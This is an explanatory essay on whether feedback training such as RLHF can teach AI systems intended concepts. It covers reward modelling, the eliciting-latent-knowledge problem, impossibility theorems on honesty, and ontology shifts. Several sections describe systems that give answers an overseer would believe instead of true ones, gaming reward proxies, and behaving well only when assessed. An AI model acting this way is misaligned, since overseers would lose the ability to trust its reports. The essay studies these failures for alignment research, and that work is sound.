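# Can human feedback teach an AI system the right concepts, and does this get harder as the system comes to know more?

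## What the question asks, and how feedback training works

Developers train AI systems partly through feedback, in which people score, rank or correct a system's behaviour, or demonstrate the behaviour they want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who give feedback usually have a concept in mind, such as honesty, considerateness or valid proof. A concept here is a way of grouping situations that a mind or a model uses to predict and to choose. But their feedback consists of reactions to particular answers, and a system can match those reactions without learning the concept behind them. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it will happen more as systems come to know more than the people who correct them.

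### One correction

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One says, in effect, that the person will be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and says it is fine to rest.

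Suppose a rater marks the warmer of two replies as better. The warmer reply is also about twice as long, opens by describing the user's feelings, and gives more specific advice. A model could fit this rating by learning a little about kindness, but it could fit it just as well by learning to write more, or to tell people that whatever they feel is normal. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF. Further comparisons help: if a rater prefers a short warm reply to a long cold one, length can't be the whole explanation. It is much less clear whether enough comparisons could ever rule out everything except kindness.

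OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this kind in the company's own products. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained using a reward meant to encourage a playful, enthusiastic style. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A later analysis found that responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Staff then compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same problems that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers that mentioned the creatures higher.

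So OpenAI had wanted to reward playfulness but had also given extra reward for mentioning creatures. The models may well have learned playfulness too, but the audit only counted words, so it could not settle that. The models also mentioned creatures where nobody had rewarded it. As mentions of goblins increased under the Nerdy instructions, they increased in nearly the same proportion without them, and GPT-5.5, which launched without a Nerdy setting, produced more of them than its predecessor. OpenAI attributes part of the spread to a loop in which its models' answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, became examples for later training.

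### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. They repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Nobody grades the model's answers at this stage. But predicting text about medicine, chess or family quarrels requires some understanding of those subjects, so the model acquires a world model, which here means whatever it has learned about how the world works, in whatever form.

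A model that has only been pretrained can respond oddly to questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences, with the dates of Bush's terms. Both models identified the president correctly but differed in how they responded.

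The standard recipe for those later stages goes back to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The developer first trains the model on many examples of questions followed by good answers, using the same next-token prediction, so that it learns to respond in that format. Then the model writes two or more answers to one prompt, and a rater marks the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that developers ask for comparisons because people often find comparing answers easier than scoring them one at a time, and do it more reliably.

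Next the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that raters would tend to prefer. In the last stage, the main model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters throughout this stage, so the main model receives human feedback only indirectly.

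### The reward formula

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects a rater's choice to the reward model's numbers. In the form that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives, with r(a) for the reward of answer a:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the reward model assigns a reward of 2 to answer a and 1 to answer b, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that a rater will choose a with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

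Training the reward model amounts to logistic regression on these differences. If the rater chooses a, the training step widens the gap between the two rewards in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the rater chooses b, the step narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73, which is larger because the model gave that choice a lower probability. Over many thousands of pairs, the rewards settle at the values that best predict the raters' choices.

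Rewards of 102 and 101 would also have given 0.73, because only the difference between rewards enters the formula. Comparisons can therefore never fix an absolute level. For this reason, a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the reward as a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly and that must be inferred. The inference also assumes that a rater's preferences don't form a cycle. If a rater prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no assignment of single numbers reproduces those choices. And 0.73 may describe one rater who wavers or a population that splits 73 to 27 over what a good answer is, since the formula is the same in both cases.

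Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective". If developers optimise the main model hard enough against this reward, it will produce answers unlike any that the raters compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the main model's distribution of answers drifts away from that of a reference model, usually a copy of the main model from before reinforcement learning. They usually measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty limits the harm a wrong reward can do, but it adds no information about what the raters meant.

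RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a coding or mathematics problem. Other AI models now supply many of the labels that people once supplied. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the main model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. None of this removes the ambiguity in the presentation example. Somebody still decides what the program checks or what the AI rater should look for, and the system still learns only from the verdicts.

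### What it would mean to transfer a concept

"Can feedback transfer a concept?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Someone may be asking whether the system has the concept at all, meaning that something in its world model groups situations roughly as the overseer (the person or mechanism that gives the feedback) does. An older image classifier had apparently learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that people and machines need shared concepts before anyone can talk of shared values. There is less reason to doubt that large language models have the concepts, because pretraining covers so much human writing about wolves, kindness and everything else. One view holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that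 later training mostly selects a format. Lambert thinks this goes too far, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to reason at length and raise its scores on other reasoning tests. He accepts a milder version for light training, in which the feedback draws out abilities the model already had.

If the system already has the concept, feedback only has to select it over other concepts that would have earned the same reward. In the goblin case, GPT-5.1 presumably had some concept of playfulness and some concept of a goblin, and the reward did not separate them cleanly.

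A system that has learned the right concept may still not act on it when nobody checks. A night-shift worker may know the safety rules and have earned praise for following them, yet drop them once the supervisor goes home. A trained system could in principle do the same, behaving in the way that was rewarded whenever it detects an assessment and acting on something else the rest of the time. In the goblin case, by contrast, a habit spread beyond the setting in which it had been rewarded. Either way, good behaviour under observation is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Researchers can also find a concept in a model's internal activity and still not know whether training selected it, or whether the model's choices depend on it.

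### What "harder" could mean

The claim that this gets harder as a system's world model grows also has more than one meaning, and people who argue about it sometimes mean different things.

On one reading, the system's concepts stop matching human ones. Rane and colleagues recall a finding about children, who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short wide glass and a tall thin one and then insist that the tall glass holds more. The child lacks the adult's concept of volume, so the two may have trouble agreeing on a fair division of juice. In the analogy, a future AI system is the adult and humanity is the child. The system's ontology, the set of basic things and properties in which it expresses its world model, might have nothing that corresponds to what people mean by "fair" or "harm". The analogy also gives some reason for optimism, because the adult can work out what the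 child means by "more". Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that very different minds studying the same world arrive at largely the same concepts, expect the mismatch to stay small in any case.

On a different reading, the system still has the human concept, but it also has other concepts that fit the same feedback. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean rabbit, undetached rabbit part, or a brief stage in a rabbit's history, and the pointing fits all of them. A learner with a detailed world model has more such candidates to confuse than a learner with few concepts, including a model of the rater. It could become a human simulator, a system that answers with what the overseer would believe, whether or not it is true. Its answers would get full marks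 as long as the overseer's beliefs determine the score. Extra knowledge might equally help the learner guess which candidate people usually intend, so having more candidates does not by itself make the right one harder to find.

On the remaining reading, the overseers may lose the ability to judge the answers at all. This can happen even if the concepts and candidates stay the same. A rater who cannot tell which of two proofs is correct can still choose one, and the reward model will still be fitted to that choice. AlphaGo, the Go program, beat one of the world's best players with a move that the player said no human would have made. Nobody could have reliably graded that move on sight, but everyone agreed on what counted as winning, so the game's result provided a verdict that didn't depend on spectators understanding the move.

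### A system ahead of its overseers

In one recent case in mathematics, nearly all potential raters are in the spectators' position. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, with claimed results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems OpenAI posed at about 4,000, so the model failed, or produced nothing worth publishing, on most of them. But specialists had been stuck on these problems, sometimes for decades.

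One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can find even an approximate solution. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood this proof or almost any of the others. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She called the central construction "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra, an AI model, what one component was supposed to do, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the text.

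Her difficulty shows that a human preference between two such proofs would be a poor training signal. It does not show that the model thinks in concepts foreign to mathematics, because she also called the paper horribly written, and bad writing alone can keep a specialist from following a proof. OpenAI had already conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covered an earlier and much smaller set of research problems, that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review", and experts are few. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty of the October manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant and one formally verified. Within a day of the release OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and it repaired or corrected fourteen more.

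For the 42% of results that had a complete certificate, Lean does part of the overseer's work by checking that the steps lead to the formal statement. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, and Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. A related problem had already appeared with OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper did not correspond, as the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. A rater who compares two pieces of medical advice or two economic policies doesn't have even the mechanical check of intermediate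 steps that mathematics has.

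## Theorems on what feedback can and cannot determine

Raters who can't follow an answer will sometimes reward a wrong one, and the system could learn something wrong as a result. But correct feedback could also be insufficient. Suppose overseers grade only the answers they can check and never make a mistake. On those questions, the true answer is also the one an overseer would believe, so we can't tell from the grades whether the system has learned to give true answers or answers that overseers would believe.

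### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. The diamond sits in a building full of sensors and actuators, which the system can combine in ways too complicated for a person to follow. The system's core is a predictor that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

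Some of these actions keep thieves out, but others might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or interfere with the camera. The predicted video looks the same either way, so people would rate it the same. But a model that correctly predicts the camera will still show a diamond after a theft must, in some form, represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the system to report such information when people ask for it.

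An obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers could train the reporter on easy cases, such as when a weak AI operates the building and any tampering is easy to spot, and hope that it keeps answering correctly in cases they can't check.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on the easy cases. To define them precisely, they suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables in which some depend on others with stated probabilities. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond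 among these points and reports which of the human's descriptions fits. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief has left a good fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on the pedestal.

One proposal for separating them with better data is to have a person operate the building, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks for only three others sees nothing wrong. Training would now penalize a system that simulates this observer. But a system could instead simulate a more diligent observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels and still miss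 an attack that relied on physics no human knows. Christiano and colleagues also consider AI assistants that help people understand more. They argue that this makes the simulated person more knowledgeable but, in the worst case, still leaves a gap between what that person understands and what the system knows.

### A thousand questions

Suppose developers ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the diamond and label every one correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator both score 1,000, so the scores give no reason to prefer either.

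Now suppose that in another batch of 1,000 questions, a thief's fake fools the overseer on 10, and the overseer marks the wrong answer as correct each time. The direct translator gives the true answer to every question and scores 990, but the human simulator predicts the overseer's mistakes and scores 1,000. Training on these scores would push the system away from honesty.

It matters that the 10 mistakes follow a pattern. If the overseer had simply pressed the wrong key 10 times at random, the human simulator would have had no way to predict when. Its best guess at each label would have been the true answer, and it too would have scored 990. (A large network might memorise the 10 slips, but that wouldn't help it with new questions.)

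Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with patterned mistakes. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could also train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that have an unusually large influence on what the reporter learns. If training takes 10,000 examples, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000. They consider the tie at 1,000 points each the deeper obstacle, because more careful labelling cannot break it.

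### Honesty, truthfulness and capability

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model training as a causal influence diagram, a network in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate nodes represent the system's decision and its reward. In one example, a system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it. However, no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward, because developers can't reward answers for matching a fact they never observe.

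Write Y for the fact in question, D for the system's answer and x for everything the system observes, including the question. An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if the system's own world model gives no other answer a higher probability:

P_A(Y = D | x) ≥ P_A(Y = y | x) for every possible answer y

The subscript A marks the system's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful when he follows them after they wrongly report an offside. So is a referee who overrules a correct report because he mistakenly believes his linesmen took bribes.

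A system is robustly capable if it adopts the policy with the highest expected reward however its circumstances change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A robustly capable system that is rewarded for true answers about the weather would stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements. This is an idealisation, since no real system is optimal under every possible change, but it is a natural one for asking what happens as systems improve.

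Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations are enough to determine the answer. Developers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, but this becomes difficult when they can't recognise which answers are true.

### The two impossibility results

In these proofs, a variable E represents the overseer's verdict on the right answer. The system receives a reward of 1 if its answer D equals E and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward for answer d is P(E = d | x). The answer with the highest expected reward is therefore always the overseer's most likely verdict, and the true value of Y affects which answer that is only through its effect on the verdict.

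An overseer makes a *learnable mistake* when

argmax_y P(E = y | x) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | x)

where argmax_y picks out the answer y with the highest probability. In words, given what the system observes, the likeliest verdict differs from the likeliest truth. Say that a certain camera trick fools the overseer 60% of the time, and that the system can recognise the trick. The false answer then has an expected reward of 0.6 and the true one 0.4. If the trick worked only 40% of the time, the true answer would pay better, even though the overseer would still make many mistakes.

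Theorem 5.1 follows almost immediately. If the overseer makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. Specifically, it is an *evaluation simulator*, the paper's term for a human simulator whose overseer may be a person or a mechanism.

The proof establishes less than the word "dishonest" suggests. Friedl and colleagues count a system as honest only if all its answers are honest, so a single predictable mistake by the overseer is enough to make the best-scoring system count as dishonest. The more explicit version in their appendix requires optimal behaviour only in the circumstances of training. A system would satisfy it by giving the overseer's wrong answer whenever it recognised the camera trick and answering honestly about everything else. In the invented example, the best-scoring system must get the 10 questions wrong, but the theorem doesn't determine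 how it answers unrelated questions.

Theorem 5.2 concerns an overseer who makes no mistakes in training. Let S be the set of circumstances available for training. The theorem assumes that

argmax_y P(E = y | x) = argmax_y P(Y = y | x) in all circumstances in S,

argmax_y P(E = y | x) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | x) in some circumstance outside S,

and that the training method is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable on S. The conclusion is that the method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

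The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the overseer's verdict. Within S, both goals lead to the same answers, so a system that always pursues the second performs perfectly throughout training but repeats the overseer's mistakes outside S. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal in new situations that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers have also produced it in experiments. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an engineer who correctly labels code as sound or faulty. A system could learn to detect all faults or only those the engineer would notice, and only code with very subtle faults would reveal the difference.

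The condition about circumstances outside S is easy to meet, since almost any overseer could be wrong about something. But the theorem shows only that, under these assumptions, developers have no guarantee of getting the honest system. "May produce" doesn't specify a probability, so the theorem would hold even if the evaluation simulator appeared in one training run out of a million. An indifferent method may also produce the honest system.

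Neither theorem involves the size of the system's world model, so neither shows that the problem gets worse as a system learns more. There is an indirect connection, because whether a mistake counts as learnable depends on x, the information the system is given. An overseer's errors may look random to a system given only the question, but become predictable if it is also given the grader's identity and the time of day.

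### What the assumptions leave open

Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define it partly in terms of the developers' ignorance: a training method is indifferent between two systems if, for all they know, it may produce either. But real training methods have an inductive bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. If developers knew that this bias favoured direct translation, the theorem would no longer apply.

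They might also add a bias of their own. Suppose a penalty on complexity takes 15 more points from the human simulator than from the direct translator. Ignoring any penalty common to both, the translator scores 990 and the simulator 985 on the batch with 10 mistaken labels. A strong enough bias towards honesty could therefore outweigh a few bad labels. A bias in the opposite direction would make things worse than the theorem describes, because the simulator would score higher even with perfect labels.

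Christiano and colleagues look for penalties of this kind, including one that uses patterns across many answers. Suppose a sequence of actions includes a memory access that looks innocent to people but corrupts the camera 49% of the time. Independently, the building has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond will then look safe in about 50% of cases. A person who doesn't know about the memory trick would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations of a safe-looking video. Averaged over all outcomes of these actions, the human simulator would therefore give each a probability of about 25%. But it would give both together a probability of only 0.5%, rather than the roughly 6% expected if the two were independent. The direct translator would report 49%, 1% and about 0.5%, as independence requires. Somebody who compared many answers might notice the correlation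 in the simulator's reports, even if they couldn't grade any single answer.

A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it could always do this, sometimes with less computation than direct translation would take. They call their argument "very far from watertight".

The theorems also assume that developers give feedback on behaviour alone. The reward depends only on what the developers can observe, which excludes the system's beliefs. If they could read those beliefs, they could reward honesty directly. Friedl and colleagues name feedback based on a system's internals as a subject for future work. There is some reason for hope. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* that probes, small classifiers trained to read facts from a model's internal activity, often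 recover the right answer when the model's output is wrong. But a human simulator may contain both the truth and a prediction of what the overseer will believe. If researchers fit a probe only to questions on which the two agree, the labels still fit both, and something else about the probe or the model has to determine which one the probe reads.

The order of the predictor's computation might help distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. In the diamond example, the predictor may compute that a theft takes place before it computes what the camera will show. A direct translator can stop at that earlier stage, whereas a human simulator seems to need the finished video. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing reporters that rely on late stages. Their counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he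 has rigged the camera, a human simulator can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. The theft itself is still undecided, so the simulator can stop earlier than a direct translator.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers share the same variables, and that every question picks out exactly one of them. So the theorems show that honest answers aren't guaranteed even when human and machine concepts match perfectly, but they can't show how much harder it is to get honest answers when the concepts differ. The definition of honesty itself relies on shared variables, because a system can't report the most probable value of a variable that its world model lacks.

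Christiano and colleagues give an example of what people might want in that situation. In their example, people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the system's world model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the system should tell them that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern they attribute to miasma. If a poisoner used the guest list to choose victims, the system should say there was no miasma. Between these cases the right answer is unclear, and they consider clarifying it a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning. For their purposes, the system only needs to answer unambiguous questions correctly, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

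### Why translation might get longer

Christiano and colleagues do have a reason to expect the problem to grow, based on the complexity penalty. A human simulator has to contain the whole human world model, including the relations between its concepts, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The penalty therefore seems to favour honest direct translation at first. But the human model stays about the same size however much the predictor learns, while the definitions may get longer as the predictor's world model gets richer, with no obvious limit. If they do, direct translation would at some point become the more complex of the two, and the penalty would start to favour the human simulator.

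One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three simple rules. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they explain the changes in terms of objects that drift, flicker and collide. The predictor tracks every cell. To report whether an object is present, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only people's rules for how objects behave, and these grow more slowly.

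Suppose the human simulator takes a million bits to write down and people recognise ten kinds of object. If each object consists of 1,000 cells and each cell takes one bit, the direct translator needs about 10,000 bits for its patterns and is far shorter than the simulator. If each object consists of a million cells, the translator needs ten million bits and is far longer.

This is an argument, not a theorem, and it depends on how the predictor's ontology changes as the predictor learns. If a richer world model still has a variable for "diamond", a question about the diamond can still be translated by looking up that variable, however much else the model contains. The definitions get longer only if the human concept breaks up into many pieces with no regularity that permits a short description. A large pattern that repeats a small one, for example, doesn't need a separate bit for every cell.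 Christiano and colleagues also imagine a predictor that models the world in low-level physics, and a direct translator that must work out from it how many people are in a room. Each further layer between the two descriptions, such as molecules, atoms or fields, could make the translation longer. They concede that this example isn't particularly realistic, and that nobody could extend it forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing deep learning models, because those models look so complicated inside.

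The difficulty of simulating a human may not be fixed either. It could be lower than assumed in the argument, because a predictor that has learned about the world has also learned about people, and a human simulator could reuse what the predictor has learned about them. It could also rise if overseers use AI assistance to understand more of what the system does, because a simulator would then have to reproduce their better-informed conclusions.

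Direct translation might also have shortcuts. A definition of "diamond" could specify that diamonds are hard, sparkly, rare and found in the Earth's mantle, and leave the training process to search the predictor's model for whatever fits, rather than list the arrangements of particles that count as diamonds. It is difficult to phrase these clues so that they don't also fit "whatever people would take for a diamond". Christiano and colleagues are also more hopeful about penalising computation time than about penalising length. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a direct translator may be able to reuse the results, while a human simulator also has to run a person's reasoning. But for a predictor with 10 trillion variables, even collecting the relevant results could take longer than simulating a person.

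The lead author put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. The report also says it is no longer clear that the problem contains any fundamental difficulty, rather than a series of technical ones.

### Inferring values when the observer assumes shared concepts

In the diamond example, people have trouble because the system's world model is richer than theirs. A system can also go wrong by failing to notice that its world model differs from theirs. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system watches a person's demonstrations and infers what the person wants.

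In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes that Alice knows too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The standard method contains this assumption. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate the reward function R, a numerical stand-in for what the person values, from the path that the person takes:

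P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) · P(R)

T describes how the world responds to actions, for example that walking up to the unlocked building gets Alice inside. The formula treats Alice as if she planned her route with the true T. Rane and colleagues replace it with T̃, the simplified picture that she actually plans with, which they call her construal. The observer then has to infer both unknowns together:

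P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Here the system has to model Alice's mistaken beliefs to learn what she wants. That same ability to model mistaken human beliefs was the source of the danger with human simulators.

How much can go wrong if the observer ignores construals? Rane and colleagues answer with a bound from earlier work. The difference in performance on the true task, between a policy learned with the construal and one learned without it, is at most

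γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is the discount rate, which is close to 1 when distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. The last factor is the mismatch between the true and the imagined probabilities of what happens next. It is the sum of the absolute differences between them, for the situation and action where that sum is largest, and it ranges from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the bound is 9.

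Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch, the rewards and the discount rate. But their formula gives only an upper bound on the damage, and for large mismatches the bound isn't informative. If Alice is certain that an open door is locked, the mismatch is 2 and the bound is 180, although no two policies could differ by more than 20 with these values of γ and R_max. The formula allows for a serious error about values, but an example is needed to show that one occurs.

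In a simulation, a person walked through a grid towards a pink or a yellow goal, past blue blocks that stood for buildings. Some squares in the blocks, called notches, were a lighter blue, and the person could walk through them. There were four kinds of person, who either understood notches or didn't and preferred either pink or yellow, and each walked through three grids. In the hard case, the person preferred pink but didn't understand notches, so they reached the pink goal in the one grid where it was accessible without notches and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with confidence that this person preferred yellow. The method that also inferred the person's construal gave the correct answer, pink. When the person understood notches, the two methods did about equally well.

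More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't correct the standard method's error, because it would count every detour to yellow as further evidence for the wrong preference. The informative grid is the one where a person can reach the pink goal without understanding notches. Without that grid, a person who prefers yellow would take much the same paths as a person who prefers pink but doesn't see how to reach it.

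Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that the notches were passable and which goal the walker preferred. In the hard case 70% identified the preference correctly, well above chance, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. People's judgements about preferences correlated at 0.970 with those of the method that inferred construals and at 0.757 with those of the standard method. A correlation over four cases is weak evidence, and most of the difference between the two figures must come from the hard case, where the standard method gave the opposite answer.

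The instructions also helped the participants considerably by explaining that walkers always choose their preferred goal if they think it is accessible, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. The participants therefore didn't have to think of this misunderstanding themselves. The successful method didn't have to generate it either, because the researchers had written the two possible construals into it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient in real settings, where people can misunderstand a situation in countless ways. To take one of their examples, a system that detects that someone isn't applying for financial support would have to consider on its own that the person may never have heard of it.

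## Arguments that alignment gets harder as a world model grows

If a direct translator's definitions keep getting longer as the predictor learns, training a system to report what it knows gets harder. Other writers reach similar conclusions without measuring the length of definitions. They point out that a goal has to be about something, and that a system which learns enough may drop that thing from its world model.

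### Diamonds after nuclear physics

Yudkowsky (2015), in the Arbital encyclopedia article *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given more computing power than anyone could physically build. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition, which avoids the difficulty of defining something like kindness. Another Arbital article, *Ontology identification problem*, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

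Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their system's world model represents each atom as a record with a type number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers write a goal that counts the type 6 records whose lists include exactly four other type 6 records. The system then runs experiments, learns nuclear physics and replaces its world model with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model has no type 6 records, so the count is zero whatever the system does.

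A person in this position would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would go on counting carbon atoms. Arbital's article calls this step utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. The result could be stranger if the programmers had let the system consider only atoms. The simplest atomic universe that fits the results of quantum experiments would contain an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the system's webcam. The system would then try to make diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what that would look like in the real world.

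The argument assumes that somebody states the goal in terms of items in the world model, and that learning later replaces those items. New physics is the most dramatic example, but a practical system would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any. It would model wings when designing an aeroplane and nuclei when designing a reactor, rather than modelling everything atom by atom. Each such improvement could break the link between the goal and actual diamonds, so on these premises more learning brings more risk.

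Rebinding can also raise questions that the old definition did not answer. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons would have had no opinion about whether diamond made from carbon-14 counts as diamond. Similarly, once people think of a person's mind as made of parts, they have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts but lack others, such as recursive language.

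A critic in the discussion below the Arbital article thinks the problem is an artefact of the example. Everyone agrees that writing a goal by pointing at records in a hand-built model doesn't work, even for diamonds. But a system that had learned from experience what the word "programmer" refers to could use the same process to work out what a programmer is under a new theory of physics. This reply suits systems trained on feedback, since nobody writes their goals by hand. However, it works only if the learning process had learned to pick out the programmer, rather than something that coincided with the programmer in the data. The critic also grants that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

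### From four squares to five

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) had already proposed a way to carry a goal from an old world model to a new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table lists the probabilities of moving from one state to another, T₀ˣ for the old model and T₁ˣ for the new one. Tables A₀ and A₁ list the probability of each observation in each state. The goal is a utility function U that assigns a number to each state of the old model.

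De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, since the correspondence can be uncertain. The utility of a new state is then the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the old states it might correspond to. He calls a second map, from old states to new ones, φ⁻¹, although it needn't be a true inverse.

Good maps should let either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc therefore chooses the maps that minimise the total mismatch:

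Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers also use to measure drift in RLHF, added up over the states. The sums over x compare predictions about the effects of actions, and the terms with A compare predictions about observations. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in the observation terms, which would make the tables the wrong size. The version here follows his description in words.)

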